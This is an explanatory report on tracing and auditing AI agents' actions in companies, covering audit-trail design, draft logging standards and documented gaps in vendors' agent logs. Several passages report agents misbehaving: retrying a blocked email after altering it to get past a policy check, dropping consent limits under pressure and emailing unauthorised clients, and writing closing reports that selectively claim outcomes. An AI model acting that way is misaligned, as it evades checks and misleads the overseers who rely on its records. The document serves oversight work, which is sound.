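# Traceable records of AI agents' actions in enterprises, and selective reporting of what agents did

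## What does it mean to trace what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with some freedom to choose its steps. Companies let agents search databases, send email, change code and make payments. Tracing an agent means using stored records to reconstruct which actions it took, in what order, with what data and on whose authority. Engineers do this routinely to find bugs. It gets harder when an outsider asks for the trace, such as a regulator or a customer with a complaint.

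Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a simple example in *Auditable Agents*. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone has to find out what happened, whether it broke the company's rules, and who or what was responsible.

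The model in this example only produces text, so it cannot open a database or a mailbox itself. To use one, it emits a tool call, a request that makes software act, for instance by sending an email with a given recipient, text and attachment. The harness is the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, and it usually writes the log as well. The operator is the company that deployed the agent and is answerable for it. The auditor is whoever checks the run later, perhaps a compliance officer or an outside firm. The auditor was not present for the run and so depends on the record, which is whatever any party stored about it.

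### Logs, audit trails and evidence

Developers keep debugging logs for their own use. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple log file in JSON, a common text format, and a malicious tool can overwrite it. This is often tolerable for debugging, because developers have little reason to forge their own error messages and a missing line delays them by only a few hours.

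An audit trail is a chronological record that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can reconstruct and check what happened. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add that it should be tamper-evident, which means that a checker can detect later changes even if nothing prevented them. They also want approvals and waivers recorded in the same trail as technical events. In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable product, and the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was running and who had approved it. In many deployments, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Their trail follows a model from training data to deployment. An agent's trail has the same purpose but must also follow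 individual tool calls.

Evidence is a narrower notion still, because a record is evidence only for or against a particular statement. A log entry with a time and a recipient supports the statement that an email went out, but not that a person approved it. A record's value as evidence also depends on who wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) borrows its title term from the courtroom for a record that rests only on its writer's word, and reserves "evidentiary" for one that an absent party can check without trusting the writer. By that standard, even a neat, chronological, tamper-evident audit trail can be entirely hearsay.

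### Accountability, auditability, auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three easily confused terms. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An operator can order an audit at any time, but the audit cannot recover a field that left no trace anywhere.

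Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from their definitions, which treat accountability as achievable only when the auditor can reach the verdict from the record. But auditability alone does not make a system accountable. For Ojewale and colleagues, accountability also requires identifiable actors, some body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a visible action record can become a substitute for responsibility where no forum can question the organisation behind it.

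### The five dimensions

Nian and colleagues say a defensible verdict on the email needs five parts: the action, its context, a finding of compliance or violation, the responsible party, and a guarantee that protects the record. Each part depends on a different property of the system, and they give metrics for each property.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate (share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all) and record fidelity (average share of required fields present for those actions) |
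| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the auditor can identify |
| Policy checkability | Does the record settle compliance? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of machine-checkable rules that the record is sufficient to decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions whose full chain of responsibility the auditor can recover |
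| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: none, append-only, hash-chained or signed |

Suppose the email record is complete except for the rows that the customer database returned. It shows the lookup's time, user and approval, and has a valid signature. An auditor can establish that the lookup was permitted, but not whether the disclosed information came from it. This is a failure of action recoverability, because the record covers the action but doesn't contain enough to reconstruct it.

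Lifecycle coverage fails differently. A record might contain the lookup and the sent email in full but omit what happened between them: the agent first tried to send another email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second version. Without the block and the retry, the email appears to have gone out without incident, and an auditor wouldn't know to ask whether the agent got around the check. A coverage percentage doesn't show how much activity is missing, since a record that covers nine phases in ten may lack a single step or a thousand. Nian and colleagues therefore also report the "gap burden", the total amount of unobserved activity.

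Policy checkability depends on which fields the log records. For example, a rule might forbid any call to an outside service after access to a certain class of data, unless something has sanitised the data before the call. Checking this rule requires a field that marks the class of data. If no entry has that field, the result is "undecidable", however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues treat this as a third outcome beside "comply" and "violate". They cover only structural rules, the kind a machine can check from fields. This excludes rules such as "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer", and the complaint about the email may well be of that kind. The auditor would then have to rely on checkable stand-ins, such as whether a person approved the recipient.

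When work passes between agents, it can become unclear who is responsible for it. For example, one agent may delegate to a second, which runs a third-party skill (an add-on with its own instructions or code), and the skill may call an outside service that returns sensitive data. A log that shows only the second agent's call identifies the immediate executor but not who started the task. Records also need evidence integrity. Even if they are complete and correct, they may be stored in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit, so an auditor can't rule out an unnoticed change. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit to one entry would break the chain.

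The dimensions are less independent than they look in these cases. When an action is entirely missing from the record, its context and policy verdict are usually missing too, and Nian and colleagues describe integrity as the foundation of the other four. They offer no formal proof that five dimensions are enough and no guidance on what score is good enough. Still, it would be hard to drop any of the five from a list of ways an audit can fail.

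### A worked example

The two metrics for action recoverability are simple enough to calculate by hand:

- Action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity = required fields present ÷ required fields, worked out for each recorded action and then averaged over those actions.

In a hypothetical run, an agent takes ten relevant actions, and the record of each needs four fields: the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the time. The log has entries for eight of the ten actions. Five entries have all four fields, and three have only the tool's name and the time.

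Action coverage is 8/10, or 0.80. Record fidelity is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/8, or about 0.81, because each complete entry earns one point and each half-filled entry earns half a point. Fidelity excludes the two actions that were not logged. If the operator deleted the three half-filled entries, fidelity would rise to 1.0 while coverage would fall to 0.50, so a vendor who reports only fidelity can look better by recording less.

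An auditor who has only the log can't calculate coverage, the share of the agent's actions that were recorded, because the log doesn't show the total number of actions. The total of ten is known here only because the example is invented. An auditor would see eight entries and couldn't tell whether any were missing.

### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was written, and it is complete if it includes every relevant action. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event), as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out.

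Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Auditable Agents*, construct a teaching case in which an agent's log carries a hash chain and a signature, and both verify. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The signature can't show which happened, since it covers only the entries that somebody supplied. A second writer, a party outside the harness with its own record of the same actions, made it possible to find the gap through reconciliation, the comparison of two records in both directions. On the five-dimension scheme, this log could earn the top grade for evidence integrity. The missing email would count against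 action coverage, but only if someone knew about it.

Completeness also depends on which actions count as relevant. A capture policy sets out in advance which actions go into the record and in what detail. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emailed quarterly updates to eligible clients while a manager pressed it to reach more people. In all fifteen runs of one condition, the agent ran at least one contact search that dropped a required limit, such as marketing consent. In two of those runs, it then emailed people outside the authorised group. A perfect log of sent emails would therefore reveal a problem in two runs (13 per cent), while a log that included the searches would reveal one in all fifteen. The firm and its data were fictional, so the percentages are weak evidence about real firms, but the difference between the two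 logs comes purely from what they cover.

### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means recording, keeping or showing only part of what an agent did, in a way that misleads about the whole. Every summary is partial, so omission alone does not make a report selective in this sense. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' own closing reports with their action logs over 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentioned on average 9.4 per cent of the actions. A low figure is to be expected, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. It is more troubling that about a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as tests passing, which readers most need to check and which are hardest to confirm directly from an action log. Reports also left out more in sessions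 where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but this is a correlation and may only mean that long, difficult sessions get thin reports.

Selective reporting in this sense does not require a motive; a bug in the harness can cause it. Opportunistic selectivity is the narrower case in which people choose what to record, keep or show in their own interest, once they know the outcome or can guess it. The company in the email case would be opportunistic if, after the complaint came in, it handed over the record of the approved send and held back the blocked first attempt. A capture policy from the previous year that never stored blocked attempts may mislead the auditor just as badly, but it is opportunistic only if the people who wrote it had a fair idea of what such attempts would reveal.

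### Why agents are harder to trace than ordinary software

These definitions apply to other software as well as AI. A payroll program also needs an audit trail, but its code fixes its steps, and an auditor can read that code. An agent's configuration lists the tools it can use, and the model chooses their order and arguments during the run. A configuration can therefore show what an agent could do, as Zhao and colleagues put it, but only a run record shows what it did. A single step may also be harmless by itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) judges harm by the whole sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted, and where the command ran. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) accordingly recommends that security incident reports include the agent's context and its degree of autonomy, both as designed and in practice.

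Delegation makes tracing harder even when logs exist. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 per cent of cases. When the agents belong to different organisations, someone also has to make their trails fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents.

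The same request can lead to different actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 identical questions and found 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents simulated office tools such as email and calendars. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69, so a log of tool names alone would make many of those runs look the same. Yagubyan found that the variation in arguments did not predict whether the task succeeded. That is reassuring for reliability but much less so for disclosure, because the recipient of an email is an argument. In some runs of Voroshilov's simulation, the agent put up to fifty client addresses in one visible field, so that every client could see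 the others, while in otherwise identical runs it did not.

Both consistency studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less. However, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found only small gains in reliability across 15 models and 24 months of releases, which gives some reason to doubt this. They also note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing. An investigator can often reproduce a fault in an ordinary program by running it again with the same input, but a second run of the agent may send a proper email, which tells the auditor very little about the first run.

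## What must a record contain, and who can write it?

Even a single email involves several parties, and each can see only part of what happens. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a fictional firm whose document agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. On 4 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to an outside address, and three separate systems log information about the email.

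### Who can record the email

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. It then makes the tool call the model requests, adds the result and sends the updated context back to the model, repeating until the task ends. When an agent sends an email outside the firm this way, six parties have something to record.

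| Writer | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The context, the model's output, the tool call with its arguments, the tool's reply | Actions outside its own code; final delivery |
| Model provider | The context it received and everything the model generated | Whether the harness carried out the call, unless a later context includes the result |
| Authorization server | Who approved which permission, for which recipient and file, and when | Whether an email followed |
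| Tool gateway (a checkpoint between harness and tools) | The call before it runs, the policy decision, the tool's reply | Calls that take another route |
| Operating system | Which process read the file and opened a network connection | Recipient and text, if the connection is encrypted |
| Mail server | Recipient, delivery time, a fingerprint of the attachment | The user who asked, the permission, sometimes the program that sent the message |

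The model provider has a copy of the request to send the email, but this doesn't prove that the email was sent, because the harness or the gateway may have refused the request. The provider's copy should also contain no trace of the credential that the harness used. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials, so that a malicious document can't cause the model to reveal them.

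A blocked email never reaches the mail server, so only a system that handles the request earlier can record the attempt. Nian and colleagues describe a gateway called Aegis, which allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. For every call, it stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. These figures come from the research group that built Aegis, so they still need independent replication.

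The mail server's log is the best evidence of delivery. In the firm's case, the server computes the attachment's fingerprint from the file it delivers rather than copying it from the agent's log. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the send at 10:02:14, and the mail server logged delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching fingerprint. But all three systems belong to the same firm, whose identity team exports one log and whose IT department exports another. The agreement between the logs therefore gives an outsider who distrusts the whole firm less assurance than agreement between three independent sources would.

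### The fields of one entry

The entry below shows how the harness could record this email. It is based on an example by Zhao and colleagues, with an invented address and result added.

```
{"id": "tx-19",
 "time": "2026-03-04T10:02:14Z",
 "agent": "doc-agent/2.4.1",
 "user": "alvarez",
 "tool": "send_email",
 "args": {"to": "counsel@example.org",
          "attachment_sha256": "9f2c...e1"},
 "grant": "g-5531",
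 "result": "accepted for delivery"}
```

The recipient and the attachment are the arguments that determine this call's effect. The entry identifies the attachment by a fingerprint, which keeps a confidential file out of the log, but an auditor can use the fingerprint only if someone has kept the file to compare it with.

The agent field needs a version because any update can change the agent's behaviour. The software's version number may not be enough to check that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented, so Zhao and colleagues would also record the model, the version of the tool definitions, and the version of each control, such as the approval step. The name must stay attached to one agent, because if a platform reused a retired agent's name, old entries would appear to describe its successor. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, stable for its lifetime.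 *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee, specifies identifiers that a platform never reassigns.

The permission field should refer to a grant, which is a permission that the authorization server issued and recorded. Two days after the first email, the fictional agent sends another attachment to a press address. Its log entry contains a confirmation from the chat interface under Alvarez's account, but no grant, and the authorization server has none that covers the email. The confirmation comes from the agent's own software, so it shows only that the interface logged a click. The firm's rule requires a grant that a signed-in person approved before sending, so the click does not meet it, although Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out.

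Whether the approval came "before sending" depends on the accuracy of the clocks. The approval is logged three seconds before the first email, but the two times come from different machines. If the authorization server's clock was four seconds slow, the approval came one second after the email.

The identifier "tx-19" lets an auditor connect entries in different logs, provided each system receives and stores it. A third email in the case has no identifier or named grant, and the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. An auditor can try to match entries by recipient, file and time instead, but this fails if the agent sends the same file to the same person twice.

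### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove in general that a machine-checkable policy is undecidable from a record that lacks a field needed to check it. A verdict requires each needed field to be recorded for at least one step of the run that could bear on the policy. If the log's design leaves out one of these fields, the field is missing from every step, and adding more entries with the same fields does not supply it.

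Suppose a firm has a log of 10,000 outside emails with attachments. The log contains everything needed to apply the following four rules, except each attachment's fingerprint.

- No outside email may leave between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. (needs recipient and time).
- A grant must name the recipient and the file (needs recipient, fingerprint and grant).
- A scanner must clear each file first (needs fingerprint and scan result).
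- No file may go to more than one outside firm (needs recipient and fingerprint).

The record is enough to decide only the first of the four rules, so its structural policy decidability rate, the share of rules that can be decided from it, is 1/4. Even ten million more entries of the same design would not change the rate, but including the fingerprint in every entry would raise it to 4/4. A system other than the harness can supply the fingerprint, because the result concerns everything in the record. If the mail server logged fingerprints and an auditor can match its entries to the agent's, the harness's omission matters much less.

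Nian and colleagues say their result isn't deep, and much of it depends on the meaning of "needed", which is stricter than an auditor requires. If a complete grant log contains no grant of any kind for an email, the email breaks the second rule whatever file it carried, yet the rule still counts as undecidable under the proposition. The proof's condition is also easy to satisfy without achieving much. A fingerprint in just one of 10,000 entries puts the field into the combined lists but leaves 9,999 emails unchecked.

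A company should write the rules it wants to check before it designs the log. If it installs a logging product first and asks about compliance later, it will not learn which rules it can check until it needs an answer.

### Two draft formats

With a common format, each company would not have to choose its own fields. Two proposals are circulating as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, and they create no legal duty.

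In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) defines a log format on behalf of CyberSecAI, a vendor that also proposes a security layer for agents' messages. When Sharif submitted version 00 in March 2026, the IETF listed it as an individual document that belonged to none of its publication streams. Version 01, submitted on 19 August, is labelled "Standards Track", but this is only the status Sharif is seeking, and the IETF has not endorsed the format.

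Version 01 has twelve mandatory fields. Several link entries in a hash chain, and the rest only partly cover the eight fields above.

| Field needed | *Agent Audit Trail*, version 01 |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Mandatory, but the model's name is optional |
| User on whose behalf the agent acts | No field |
| Tool | Mandatory for tool calls |
| Arguments that set the effect | Fingerprint only |
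| Permission | Optional; names the mechanism, such as an API key, and not the grant |
| Result | One-word outcome, plus a fingerprint of the tool's reply |
| Time | Mandatory |
| Shared identifier | Mandatory within the trail, with no rule for outside systems |

The draft's own example shows the gaps. A payment agent transfers £500, and six entries record the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the decision to pay, the payment and the close. The entries show that the check came back clear and that the agent approved the payment under version 3.2 of a payment policy. The amount appears only because an optional cost field happens to hold it. Neither the payee nor the person who requested the payment appears in readable form.

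Sharif leaves out readable arguments to keep personal data out of the trail. A company that wants the originals must store them in a separate system and link them to the trail. Anyone who has the originals can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it matches. The trail can therefore show who received the money only if someone has kept the originals, which the format does not require.

Version 01 fixes a weakness of version 00, which let a company write every entry after the fact. Such a log could conform fully without offering any evidence that actions had to pass a policy check first. Each entry must now state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, and entries for refused decisions must be written beforehand. Under the draft, systems that EU law classes as high-risk should record two entries for every payment or message, one for the authorization and one for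 the outcome.

The format also records who wrote the trail. An agent with weak or self-issued credentials may log its own actions. For agents with stronger credentials, a separate component such as a gateway should write the trail and identify itself in each entry. Sharif argues that this component has no incentive to omit or alter records. That is a fair point about separating the log from the agent, but the operator usually controls both the agent and the gateway, and may have an incentive to omit or alter records itself.

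The other proposal has more institutional backing. An IETF working group has taken on the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework for identifying agents and granting them permissions. The group appears to have started from a July 2026 description of the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, who come from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Zhao and colleagues report that by September the group's draft listed seven minimum audit fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that set its effect, such as a recipient. The security organisation OWASP asks for those arguments to be recorded in its 2026 list of risks for agent applications.

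An AIMS log that met only the minimum could thus record that an agent asked to send an email without recording to whom. Sharif's format at least stores a fingerprint of the answer, but AIMS handles permission better. It does not accept a confirmation in a chat window until someone binds it to a grant from the authorization server. AIMS leaves the content of policies to each company, so a company can require each grant to name the recipient and the file, as the fictional firm's own rule does. A company could combine the two drafts, but it would still have to add the readable arguments itself.

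### Reasoning that the operator cannot see

A model may generate intermediate text, usually called its reasoning, before it makes a tool call. The model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider decides how much of this text reaches the operator. If the provider returns only a summary, the harness can store only the summary. If it returns an encrypted block, the harness can store the block and pass it back with the next request, but the operator cannot read it.

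No log format can recover reasoning text that the provider doesn't return. Sharif's format has an optional field for a fingerprint of the reasoning, but if the provider returns only a summary, the field would hold a fingerprint of that summary. The fingerprint could later show that the company had not altered the summary, but not that the summary was faithful to the full text. Only the provider could supply the full text, and only if it had kept it.

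The loss is tolerable for many audits. None of the four rules about attachments depends on the model's reasons, and a harness can record all the context it sent to the model. If a document in the folder contained a hidden instruction to email the press, the instruction would be in that context. The reasoning matters more when the context contains several plausible causes and an investigator wants to know which one led the model to act. Even complete reasoning would not show what Alvarez understood when the confirmation appeared, and according to Zhao and colleagues, none of the firm's records could.

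### Decisions made before the run

The fictional agent's task involved one outside lawyer, but the agent could email any address because the firm's list of permitted tools set no limit on recipients. Someone chose that setting or failed to notice it, and an auditor cannot identify that person from any log of the run.

Ojewale and colleagues want records to include governance entries for such decisions alongside the technical entries. Governance entries include approvals, waivers (exceptions to a rule) and attestations (statements in which someone vouches that something is true), and each gives its reasons and scope. In one of their scenarios, a health system introduces an AI assistant that drafts visit notes for a small group of doctors, then extends it to many more. Months later, the health system's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Like the bank's reviewers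 in the mortgage case, the office needs to know which version was running and who approved it. It also needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged and what risk assessment supported the wider rollout. No log of the assistant's output contains the approval or the risk assessment.

Ojewale and colleagues would also version prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, with a name and a time recorded for each change. The "2.4.1" in the email entry would then link that email to the person who approved the version and any conditions they attached.

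Governance entries are harder to collect than tool calls because software can log every tool call automatically, while an approval entry exists only if someone follows the approval procedure. A missing entry may mean that nobody approved the change, or that a manager agreed to it verbally and nobody recorded it.

### When one agent delegates to another

The sample entry has one user and one agent, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain of authority, from a human user to the operator, then to an orchestrator agent that plans the work, sub-agents that carry out parts of it, and finally the tool. Based on a review of 89 sources, the paper concludes that few documented deployments can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest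 it afterwards.

Delegation between agents can mislead an auditor even when every log entry is accurate. Suppose an employee asks a planning agent for a case summary, and the planning agent passes the job to a document agent with wider access than the employee has. The document agent attaches a file the employee could not have opened. The document agent's access is valid and its log is correct, but nobody with authority over the file asked the agent to send it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. To detect it, an auditor needs to know the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

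Surapani and colleagues also distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. An incoming email from a stranger may contain the sentence that prompted the agent to attach the file. The line of authority would still run from the employee to the mail tool, even though the instruction came from the stranger. The record therefore has to show both who delegated the task and where the content that prompted a tool call came from.

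Nian and colleagues measure attribution by working backwards from the tool. In this example the chain has four links: mail tool, document agent, planning agent, employee. If the log omits the planner, an auditor recovers only the first two links, even if the employee's name appears elsewhere, because nothing connects that name to the email. Their main metric counts only complete chains, so it gives the action no credit. Missing links are the weak point of Aegis, which captures the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain above them.

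Under Sharif's format, the delegating agent writes an entry with the other agent's identifier and a fingerprint of the task. When the work splits into parallel paths, each path gets its own session. The parent's entry must refer to the new session, but the draft lists no field for that reference, and the new session's first entry has no field that points back to the parent. An auditor who starts with the disclosed email would have to search for the parent session, which may belong to another company. Kasselman and colleagues also note that a tool can itself be another agent. The caller may then have no indication that it delegated anything, and its log would show an ordinary tool call.

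When the logs are gone, the output text may still show which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that uses a secret key to hide a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens, the small units in which a model writes, to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, against at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. The operator has to build in the signal before the run. An auditor might then learn which agent wrote the disclosed paragraph, but not whether anyone had authorised the email.

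## Where do records of agents' actions go missing?

A company can log every field an auditor needs and still be unable to show what its agent did. The agent may have run in a product the log doesn't cover, or the provider may have deleted the entries before anyone asked to see them. Information can be lost at six stages between an agent's action and the person who later asks about it, and the loss at any stage can be accidental or opportunistic.

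| Stage | Accidental form | Opportunistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents are covered | A team adopts an agent product that the company's log does not cover | A manager moves a sensitive task to that product because it leaves no log |
| What is captured | A software fault leaves a file's name out of the entry | An administrator turns recording off before a risky run |
| What is kept | The provider deletes old entries before the company copies them | The company shortens its retention period after a complaint |
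| What is reviewed | Reviewers read the sent emails and never look at the searches behind them | The company gives reviewers only the emails because the searches look bad |
| What is disclosed | An export misses entries that arrived late | The company runs several exports and hands over the most flattering one |
| What the agent says it did | The agent reports using a filter that did not work | The company forwards the agent's favourable summary and withholds the log |

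The opportunistic forms in the table are hypothetical. The gaps documented at Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are faults or product limits, and there is no evidence that anyone created them to hide something. However, Microsoft reportedly chose to stay silent about one of them.

### Which agents are covered

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can use a person's files and connected services. In March 2026, while it was still a research preview, its activity did not appear in customers' audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, through which a company's compliance staff download records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic disclosed this on a help page, *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, and advised organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. But it also turned Cowork on by default, so a company whose administrators missed the page could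 have had unlogged agents without choosing to. Syracuse University's guidance, *Claude Cowork*, pointed users instead to Claude's chat and coding products, which it described as covered by audit logs.

Anthropic has since closed much of this gap. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a trial version of the missing coverage, and *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the vendor Harmonic Security, dates the general release to 26 August 2026. Cowork is still on by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, but its sessions now appear in the Compliance API. They are still missing from the separate audit log export. The events listed in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* cover matters such as sign-ins, projects, chats and uploaded files, and none is specific to Cowork. A company that treats this export as a complete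 record will therefore miss what Cowork did.

How an employee signs in can also determine whether a record exists. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally leaves a transcript that Enterprise customers can retrieve. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the exceptions are sessions that use a developer's API key, run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms, or run on cloud infrastructure instead of the user's machine. A company may therefore have a transcript of one engineer's session but not another's, even if both gave the agent the same task.

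OpenAI has a similar exclusion for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. As of July 2026, Atlas sent nothing to OpenAI's compliance logs, and OpenAI warned that a business customer's retention and deletion rules might not cover the Atlas agent's activity.

Administrators can look up exclusions like these, but they don't know to look for agents that employees run without the company's knowledge. Voroshilov lists such agents as a separate failure in the Hong Kong asset manager study but does not test them, because a simulation of one known agent cannot show how many unknown ones a company has.

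### What is captured

Microsoft 365 Copilot can summarise a company's documents, and the audit log is supposed to show which files it opened and for whom. In 2025, some entries did not name the file. Zack Korman noticed this on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log, and reported it to Microsoft at once. He later described the case in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a post for Pistachio, the security-training company where he works. Korman found he could produce the gap deliberately with any file. Since he had first found it by chance, he concluded that ordinary use had probably left gaps in many customers' logs. The inference is reasonable, but he had no count of the affected entries.

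Korman calls the resulting log "empty". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* specifies that Copilot's interaction did produce an audit event, but the event lacked the file's name. A reviewer who compared the number of interactions with the number of entries would therefore have found nothing missing.

Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, but Microsoft's reporting system still listed the case as one its engineers were trying to reproduce. On 2 August, Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. He asked when it would assign a CVE, a public identifier that lets customers look up a known vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action, and this fix would reach them automatically. When Korman objected that this was not its published policy, Microsoft said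 it had rated the flaw "important", below the "critical" rating that would have required a CVE. Korman says Microsoft told him on a 14 August call that it had no plans to tell customers.

Microsoft's position is known mainly through Korman's account of these exchanges. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* relies on his post alone and uses the word "reportedly" for Microsoft's decision not to notify customers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* lists an article in The Register whose headline calls Microsoft "mum". Korman accepts that the refusal to issue a CVE was consistent with Microsoft's policy, though he disagrees with the policy.

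Microsoft argued that customers didn't need to do anything, which is true for future log entries but doesn't help with old ones. A company investigating who read a confidential file in June 2025 needs to know that the log may not name that file, and it won't learn this from installing the fix. The affected period may also be long, since heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had demonstrated the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. When Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix, the audit record listed the files again, but this was a single test.

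Weeks later, another company found gaps in the log of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. This log is supposed to record changes that people make to an agent, which an auditor needs in order to know how the agent was set up at the time of a run. As described in Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. They found no entries for four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged:

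- changes to how users sign in to the agent
- changes to the agent's own conversation logging
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of the agent

Microsoft reproduced the fault and fixed logging for all four events by early October 2025. For a fifth event, it told Datadog that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation instead. By mid-November, the entries for sign-in and conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January 2026, after which Datadog saw one of the two events some of the time. On 2 March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Datadog reported on 10 March that it persisted.

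The missing entry for conversation logging is a particular problem. If the audit log doesn't record that someone turned off an agent's conversation log, an auditor can't tell whether nobody used the agent or its log was off. Sign-in records from other Microsoft systems could still show who was using Copilot Studio during the gap, but not what they changed. Anthropic's Compliance API handles this better. While a customer has it turned off, ordinary events go unrecorded and nobody can recover them, but it still records who turned it off and when, so the company can't easily hide the gap.

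Some records are missing or incomplete because of default settings. Companies can stream Cowork events to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, no data flows until an administrator sets up a destination, and current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the company turns them on. By default, the entry for a sent email would show that Cowork called a tool, whether the call succeeded and whether the user approved it, but not who received the email. This default is sensible for privacy because tool inputs can contain sensitive data, but it makes the record much less useful for investigating a complaint about a wrong recipient.

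The Compliance API's transcripts include tool inputs and results, but by default they cut each one off at 10,000 bytes. They also leave out the contents of images and PDFs. If the disclosed information came from the end of a long database result, the default transcript could omit it, and an investigator would have to request the longer version.

### What is kept

OpenAI keeps compliance logs for its business and university customers for 30 days, and those who need them longer have to download them continuously. In the example of the email that disclosed too much, the recipient complained the next day. If the complaint had come after six weeks, the log would have been gone unless the company had made its own copy. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* gives longer retention periods for most records.

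| Record | Default period | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: compliance logs | 30 days | Customers can keep their own copies |
| Anthropic: activity feed (who did what, without the content) | 6 years | Customers' retention settings do not affect it |
| Anthropic: transcripts of sessions on users' computers | 6 years | The customer's own period, if set; 30 days for organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law |
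| Anthropic: transcripts of Cowork sessions in the cloud | No fixed period | Users can delete them |
| Anthropic: chats | Indefinite | The customer's own period, if set; users can delete them |
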